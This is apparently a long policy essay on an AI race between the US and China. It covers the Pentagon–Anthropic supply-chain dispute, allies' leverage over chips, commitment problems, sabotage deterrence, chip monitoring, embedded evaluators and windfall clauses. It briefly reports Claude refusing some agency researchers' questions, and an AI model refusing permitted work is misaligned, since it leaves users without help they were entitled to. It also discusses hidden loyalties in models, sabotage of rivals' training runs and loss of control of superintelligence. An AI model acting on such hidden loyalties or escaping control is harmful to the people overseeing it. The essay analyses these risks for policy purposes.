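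They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. They also say governments should write similar rules for military AI and make sure that no single official controls it. Amodei similarly worries that a handful of people could run an army of drones, leaving too few "fingers on the button".

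No army could carry out a coup with AI alone today, because armies still depend on people for most of their work. A strict rule against AI helping with coups also has risks. An AI that mistook a lawful order for part of a coup might refuse to defend the country, and an enemy could try to trick it into making that mistake. These are good reasons to test such a rule carefully but weaker reasons to delay it, because people who already control a loyal army of machines would have no reason to adopt it.

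### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, a leading AI company, fought over limits of this kind. The Defense Department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under terms written for government. In September 2025 it demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of the model. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, by Anthropic's account, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

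Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until the 27th to drop those two as well, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's account. Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days. The label comes from laws meant to protect military systems against enemy sabotage, and no American company had publicly received it before, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

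The government has a serious case. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that authority over the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters did not choose Amodei, and a soldier whose AI refuses an order in battle may die. The government also cited two incidents, which Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes. At one agency, Claude would not answer questions from researchers, and Anthropic once objected that an operation the department was considering would break the company's terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

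But the department could have stopped buying Claude without labelling Anthropic a security risk. The label also bars other contractors from using Claude in their military work. The department's own behaviour also weakens its claim that Anthropic is a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

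Hegseth had issued the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged its use under each law in a different court. The first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary". In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the label under this law was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. The second law covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious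 intent.

Both rulings are in force. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

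The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that the company's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. The appeals court, which ruled in his favour, described only the two narrower limits. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's earlier terms or exaggerating.

A promise to use AI only lawfully is weaker than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers decide first what is lawful. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and the air force and said he didn't want lawyers to be "roadblocks" to the president's orders. American law also leaves room for a great deal of surveillance. Agencies have bought Americans' location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into a detailed picture of nearly everyone's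 life.

The court's worry about Anthropic and the coup researchers' worry about secret loyalties both concern a developer that can shape how an army's AI behaves. Anthropic stated its two limits openly, which makes them very different from a hidden loyalty, but an army can't easily verify that a developer has added nothing else. Congress could reduce both problems by writing the limits into law and having independent experts test military models against them. The limits would then bind every supplier, whereas now the Pentagon can replace a company that refuses with one that doesn't. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's refusal.

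The dispute is some evidence about how a leading democracy would behave. The US government punished Anthropic for limiting the use of its AI in surveillance and autonomous weapons. One court stopped part of the punishment, while another allowed the rest. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A Chinese company could not have sued the army, much less won part of the case. But these checks protected the company better than the public, since no court has required the Pentagon to accept the two limits.

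### Whom people abroad trust

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. A median of 55 per cent trusted their own government, though only 44 per cent of Americans did.

The United States did better than China in this survey, but the survey asked about regulation, not about who should have the most powerful AI, so the answers don't amount to support for an American lead. The European Union came first although it has no company at the frontier, perhaps because people associate it with rules. The survey also predates the Fable 5 order and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Much of the world has yet to be persuaded that it would be safer under either the United States or China. More general polling by Gallup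 has found that more people worldwide disapprove than approve of each country's leadership.

### What Japan and other allies could do

A leading state may stop sharing technology with its allies, as the United States did in the 1940s. Britain had helped to develop the atomic bomb, and wartime agreements promised continued cooperation and gave it a say over the bomb's use. In August 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the sharing, and many members didn't know about the agreements. Britain decided to build its own bomb, tested it in 1952, and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The United States resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958, when Britain had expertise of its own to contribute.

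Japan could try the same approach with AI. Even a domestic model a year behind the frontier would make an American threat to cut off access less frightening. Japan might also be able to trade its robotics skill and industrial data for access to stronger models. Open-weight models would be a cheaper safeguard against losing access.

The United States also needs its allies' chip industries to keep its lead. Anthropic credits the democratic lead to companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as American ones. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips, South Korean companies make most of their fast memory, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. If these countries acted together, they could considerably slow the growth of American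 computing power. Japan and the Netherlands don't simply do as Washington says. According to the Cairo Review, the American export controls of 2022 drew them into the contest with China unwillingly, and both still resist parts of the controls.

Such pressure can backfire. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip-making materials to South Korea. South Korean factories kept running, and their owners found other suppliers and developed local ones. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, but its customers now had a lasting reason to depend on it less. The United States would also look for other suppliers and develop its own, and it would have more money to do so.

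The leader could also retaliate against allies that cut off its supplies. Japan relies on American nuclear weapons and some 55,000 American troops for protection against China and North Korea, and Taiwan could hardly defend itself alone. An ally that cut off supplies to protest against American surveillance would risk its own defence. Allies might take that risk if the leader threatened their independence, but probably not if it only charged them more or spied on them a little more. If the leader made such changes gradually, it could go quite far before its allies agreed to act.

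Smaller demands are more realistic. While American companies still need allies' machines and materials, those allies could ask for notice before Washington cuts off their access to a model, a role in testing the strongest systems, and a share of the computing power that their factories help to produce. A group of supplier countries could ask for more than Japan could alone. They would do better to ask soon, because a leader with much better AI might learn to make its own photoresist and chip-printing machines.

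## Why promises of restraint are hard to believe, and what could change that

An ally can bargain with a leading state as long as the leader needs its chips or machines, but a rival usually has less to offer. Even if the leader promises restraint and means it, the rival has to consider whether the leader will keep that promise once it no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise that it will later gain by breaking. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how such problems cause wars. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be a peaceful deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it but would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Each can expect 40 from war (half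 of 100, minus 10), so both would gain from any deal that gives each more than 40.

Now suppose that one state is growing stronger, and that next year its chance of winning a war will be 90 per cent. It could then expect 80 from a war and would accept nothing less, which leaves at most 20 for the other state. The rising state may sincerely offer an even split today, but no court can hold it to that offer next year. The declining state therefore does better to fight now, when it can expect 40 from a war. The prospect of a much worse bargain may lead it to fight even if it is sure that nobody will ever invade it. German generals argued along these lines before the First World War, when they expected Russia to finish rearming by about 1917.

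Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced several apparently different causes of war to large, rapid shifts in power. In the example, next year's deal can still give the declining state 40 if its rival's chance of winning rises by no more than 20 percentage points, but not if it rises further. The limit is 20 points because the two states would together lose 20 of the 100 at stake by fighting. AI that speeds up its own development could shift power faster than factories or armies ever have, so it might leave very little time for bargaining.

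### An example in two steps

Suppose a leader will soon be so far ahead in AI that nobody can stop it. In the first step, its follower either attacks the leader's data centres or waits. If the follower waits, the leader becomes unbeatable and, in the second step, either holds back or dominates. With invented payoffs:

| Outcome | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| The follower waits and the leader holds back | 60 | 40 |
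| The follower waits and the leader dominates | 90 | 5 |
| The follower attacks | 10 | 20 |

Both sides prefer restraint to an attack. But once an ambitious leader becomes unbeatable, its payoff is 90 if it dominates and only 60 if it holds back. The follower foresees this and expects a payoff of 5 if it waits and 20 if it attacks, so it attacks. The leader ends up with 10, although it would have accepted 60 beforehand.

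A follower may also attack a well-meaning leader. Suppose dominating others would be worth only 50 to the leader, so that it would in fact hold back. An ambitious leader would make the same promise, so the follower cannot tell the two apart. If the follower thinks the leader is well-meaning with probability q, it expects 40q + 5(1 − q) from waiting, which is more than the 20 it expects from attacking only if q is above 15/35, or about 43 per cent. The follower also has to allow for the leader's successors, who have not made the promise.

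Critics of AI companies have a similar difficulty with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal.

The follower's decision depends heavily on the likely results of an attack. If the leader might answer with nuclear weapons, attacking could be worth less than 5, and the follower would then wait no matter how little it trusted the leader. Israel bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's in 2025, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons. In 1964 the United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first nuclear test and decided against it.

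Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give further reasons to doubt that anyone would attack. Officials will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and bombs or cyber attacks might not destroy a rival's programme. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and his co-authors think a state might take such a risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

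### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain dominance through AI. They think fear of sabotage will discourage such attempts. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

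A state could begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the great powers can already do this to each other. To keep this mutual threat stable, they recommend that states make clear which actions would bring which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and let AI systems help with inspections so that human inspectors see fewer secrets.

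In the two-step example, the follower already has the power to attack, but the leader goes ahead anyway and both lose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the leader to see the attack coming and stop early enough to avoid it. That requires the follower to know what the leader is doing, and the leader to know where to stop.

It is hard to know what the leader is doing. A satellite can find a data centre but can't show how good the model inside is, and an attack that comes a month too late may be useless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that spies and hackers can learn a great deal from companies with poor security. This is a fair point about today's companies, but it would become weaker if they improved their security, as most people want them to, so that criminals and hostile states can't steal their models.

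It is also unclear where AI development should stop. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves a little with every model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most worried about fully automated recursive self-improvement, which they call an intelligence recursion. But a company could approach this gradually, handing 80 per cent of its research to AI one year and 95 per cent the next. A rival that draws the line early has to threaten war over what Rendall and colleagues call "ostensibly harmless activity", a threat few leaders would believe, but waiting may leave it no time to act. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that deterrence can work without perfect information or perfectly clear lines.

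Sabotage could also lead to a wider war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that states can start with quiet cyber attacks and would need bombs only if these failed. But a quiet attack may not deter a company, because the company may blame its own engineers for the failed training run. It can also keep copies of its model elsewhere and start again. To be sure of stopping a rival for long, a state would probably have to do something visible, and the rival might then retaliate.

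Deterrence by sabotage is therefore much less reliable than nuclear deterrence. It could still give both sides a reason to accept inspections, since a leader that let its rival inspect its work would face less risk of being sabotaged on suspicion.

### Whether a race for dominance defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing is also a reason not to race. Supporters of racing want the United States to build superintelligence first because they think it would bring decisive military power. If they are right and China knows it, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States succeeds. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race could threaten the security and democracy it is meant to protect, because it raises the danger of losing control of the AI and the winning government could use its new power against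 its own citizens.

They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other won't. In the invented example, inspections could solve such a dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side prefers to race whatever the other does, so knowing that its rival has stopped would not be enough to make it stop.

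Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race differently. A country might lose it, provoke a war, or lose control of superintelligence, and they consider the last by far the worst. They also criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead, spend part of it on safety and then negotiate from strength. His plan assumes that China won't attack first and that a victorious American government will care about safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt both assumptions.

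The argument about war holds only if China believes that superintelligence is close and decisive. If Chinese officials regard it as science fiction, as Rendall and his co-authors think officials often will, the United States could race for some time without provoking an attack. The argument about losing control holds whatever China believes. Its strength depends on how hard superintelligence is to control, which is uncertain, and on how much a race shortens the time for safety work. So the danger of losing control is a stronger reason for the leader not to race than the danger of a preventive war, at least until more governments take superintelligence seriously.

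### What an unverified promise was worth

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it doesn't provide for inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention as soon as it opened for signature in 1972. About two years later it founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that it used as cover for expanding its biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

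The United States had ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but many people in the Soviet programme didn't believe it. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat and emigrated in 1992, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991. The Biological Weapons Convention didn't stop the Soviet Union from cheating, and it gave the United States no way to prove that it was complying.

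The American government could risk accepting unverified promises of restraint on biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons and thought biological ones unreliable in battle. A state can accept an unverified promise if it would survive being deceived. It would be much more reckless to accept one from a rival whose secret AI project might give it decisive power.

Diplomats spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, saying that inspectors might learn commercial and military secrets and would still miss cheaters. AI developers could make the same objection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has done better. Its inspectors can visit chemical plants, and in 2023 they confirmed that the last declared stockpile was gone, although Syria had kept some of its weapons undeclared.

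### Monitoring chips and data centres

Monitoring could make a leader's promise believable even to a follower that doesn't trust the leader. In the invented example, an ambitious leader gets 90 if it breaks its promise and nobody notices in time, but only 10 if the follower finds out and attacks. If the chance of discovery is d, the leader expects 90 − 80d from breaking its promise. When d is above 37.5 per cent, this is less than the 60 it gets by keeping its promise, so even an ambitious leader would keep it and the follower can wait.

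*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check for forbidden training runs. Each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that the recorded runs could have produced the snapshots. They would need to examine only a small sample of chips. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one from the secret run (1 − 0.99^300).

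This works only for chips the inspectors know about. To catch smuggled or secretly made ones, they would also need records from chip factories and a way to trace the chips that leave them. Someone could also tamper with the chips to make them save false snapshots. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Monitoring would then have worked only temporarily, though perhaps for many years.

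The two governments also distrust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown features, which Nvidia denied. Amodei supports a chip security bill in Congress, thezvi reports, but Beijing is unlikely to accept American chips that send monitoring data only to Americans. Both sides would probably trust a system only if engineers from both countries had examined its hardware.

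### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies also need ways to believe each other's promises. Amodei proposed in September that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. He compared it with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

Anthropic started with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to see this material and tell the public what they conclude from it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.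 Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work.

Evaluators like these could tell OpenAI whether Anthropic really waits 14 days before it uses a new model for research, so OpenAI would not have to rely on Anthropic's word. OpenAI has also promised to admit evaluators. If METR reported that both companies were keeping their promises, each would have less reason to speed up for fear of the other.

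Six people may be too few to assess AI risks at Anthropic, even with employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says they will spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents. He notes that large banks have whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. thezvi thinks companies have already given evaluators less than they promised, because full access would expose their intellectual property.

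Evaluators can also find a problem and be unable to stop it. Supervisors at the US Federal Reserve knew about serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but they didn't force the bank to fix them soon enough. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing a report, but Anthropic hasn't announced anything that would let METR halt a training run. The arrangement is also voluntary, so Anthropic could end it.

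Even if the evaluators did everything right, they would be of limited use to Beijing. METR is an American organisation that studies the risks of models. It wouldn't necessarily learn how the American government used those models on secret military networks, where a Chinese official would expect a bid for dominance to begin.

### Putting restraint into law

A company can withdraw a promise of restraint by publishing a blog post. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents Anthropic's recent delays as experiments, not permanent commitments. In his November essay, he proposes making such restraint compulsory for frontier companies through a law based on five principles.

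Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began to train it, when they began to use it internally and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for dangers in biology, cyber security, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators and observe Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Regulators could also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but he leaves the levels for an agency to set.

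Under a law like this, each American company would know that its rivals faced the same wait and the same inspectors. The law might also reassure China a little, because Chinese officials could read it and see whether regulators enforced it, and repealing it would take a vote in Congress. But Amodei would combine it with tighter chip controls and limits on China's remote use of foreign data centres, which would undo some of that reassurance. The law would bind companies but not the president. The order against Fable 5 showed that an American government can restrict a model for reasons it doesn't fully explain, and power over dangerous models might tempt an administration to keep the best ones for itself.

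Companies could also obey the letter of the law while evading its purpose. thezvi doubts that anyone can write rules for risk reports that a determined company couldn't get around, and says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's regulators and another that it actually follows.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts doubt his rules would stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would be easier to understand than a set of thresholds, and so perhaps easier for other countries to copy. But a secret project would have no competition, so the reward for breaking the ban would be enormous. A worldwide ban would therefore need better monitoring than a slowdown.

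### Joint projects

If the United States and China built advanced AI together, neither would have to fear the other's lead. Rendall and colleagues review proposals for either an international agency to regulate superintelligence or a single international project with a monopoly on the most advanced research. A follower that belonged to such a project would have little reason to attack it, because an attack would destroy its own work too.

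The Baruch Plan offered something similar for atomic energy and failed because neither superpower would give up its protection first. A joint AI project would face the same problem and others. A member could learn everything the project had discovered, then leave and continue alone with a head start, or it could run a secret project at home all along. The members would also have to agree on who gave the joint system its orders, and a body with a monopoly on superintelligence might become too powerful to control.

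The countries that took superintelligence most seriously would find it hardest to cooperate on building it, because they would expect it to give some countries power over others. Rivals do build some things together, such as ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France whose members include China, Russia and the United States, but nobody expects ITER to give its members power over each other.

Joint research on safety is more realistic. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent this. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Rendall and his co-authors suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international meetings on AI safety as a first step. But some safety methods also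 make AI more useful, so governments might be reluctant to share them. China might also race with more confidence if it could control its AI better.

### Sharing the winnings

Under a windfall clause, the winner of a race gives much of its profit to good causes, which makes losing less bad. Bova and colleagues added such a clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model to find out whether companies would want to sign it.

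The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Competitors don't value the donations as highly as their own profits, so the model has a number f, between 0 and 1, for how bad a donation seems compared with keeping the money. At f = 0 a donation is as good as a profit, and at f = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. (Bova and colleagues call this the donation enmity.) The clause makes a safe win worth 1 − τf to the winner instead of 1, and it reduces the enmity between competitors from e to

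e(1 − τ)/(1 − τf).

In the case used earlier, the leader is ahead by D = 0.3 and the enmity is e = 0.6. Without a clause, the leader's safety and payoff are both 0.5, and the follower's payoff is 0.2. If f = 0.3 and both companies promise to give away 59 per cent of the prize, the enmity falls to 0.3, which is low enough for the leader to be completely safe. The leader's payoff rises to 0.82 and the follower's to 0.58. The leader gives away most of the prize and is still better off, because it no longer has an even chance of causing a disaster.

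Companies may also have to decide before they know who will lead. For two companies with e = 0.5 and a maximum capability of µ = 2, the model gives an average risk of disaster of 23 per cent. Bova and colleagues find that if f is no more than about 0.4, both companies would gain by promising to give away the entire prize, which removes the risk. More competitors and greater enmity make the clause more attractive because they increase the risk it would remove. The clause could take effect only once every competitor had signed, so that none could benefit without joining.

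Bova and colleagues call the clause highly credible because companies rarely want to leave it when they learn who is ahead. But that reason applies only before somebody wins. Afterwards, in the example above, the winner gets 1 if it keeps everything and 0.82 if it honors the clause. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The clause therefore makes a race safer only if competitors believe the winner will honor it, and the commitment problem gives them a reason to doubt that. OpenAI abolished its cap on investors' profits before there was any windfall to share.

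A company could make the promise more believable by handing over shares now instead of promising profits later. If thousands of foreign pension funds already owned part of the company, breaking its word would mean taking something from them, and people would notice sooner. The same idea might work between states. In the two-step example, if the follower could count on 15 instead of 5 even under a dominant leader, it would wait with only 20 per cent confidence in the leader's good intentions, instead of 43 per cent. But an unbeatable state can seize shares as easily as it can break a promise, so handing them over helps most while the lead is still modest.

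### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. When Xi visited Washington a few days later, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

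An incident channel helps when one side knows something the other doesn't, which Fearon treats as a separate cause of war. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station on their own, Washington could tell Beijing before it mistook the break-in for an attack. But the channel does nothing to hold a future leader to its promises of restraint.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's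 foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said on television the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese account that Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes is vaguer. In it, Xi calls on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention weapons.

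If the two presidents did agree to this, their promise goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it would be very hard to check, because a missile looks the same in flight whether a person or a computer chose the target, and neither army would let the other inspect its command software.

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Anthropic, the companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It could still be useful if each company publishes its auditors' findings, since the others could then see who was keeping the agreement.

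Japan has pressed for international cooperation on AI since 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies and started the Hiroshima AI Process. That year the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published companies' own reports on how they follow the code, but it doesn't check whether the reports are true. More than 50 countries support the Hiroshima process, though China is not one of them.

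Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there to have experts from both countries test the same model and compare results. Neither government would have to reveal its best system, and the experts would get some practice checking each other's claims before either country has to rely on them.
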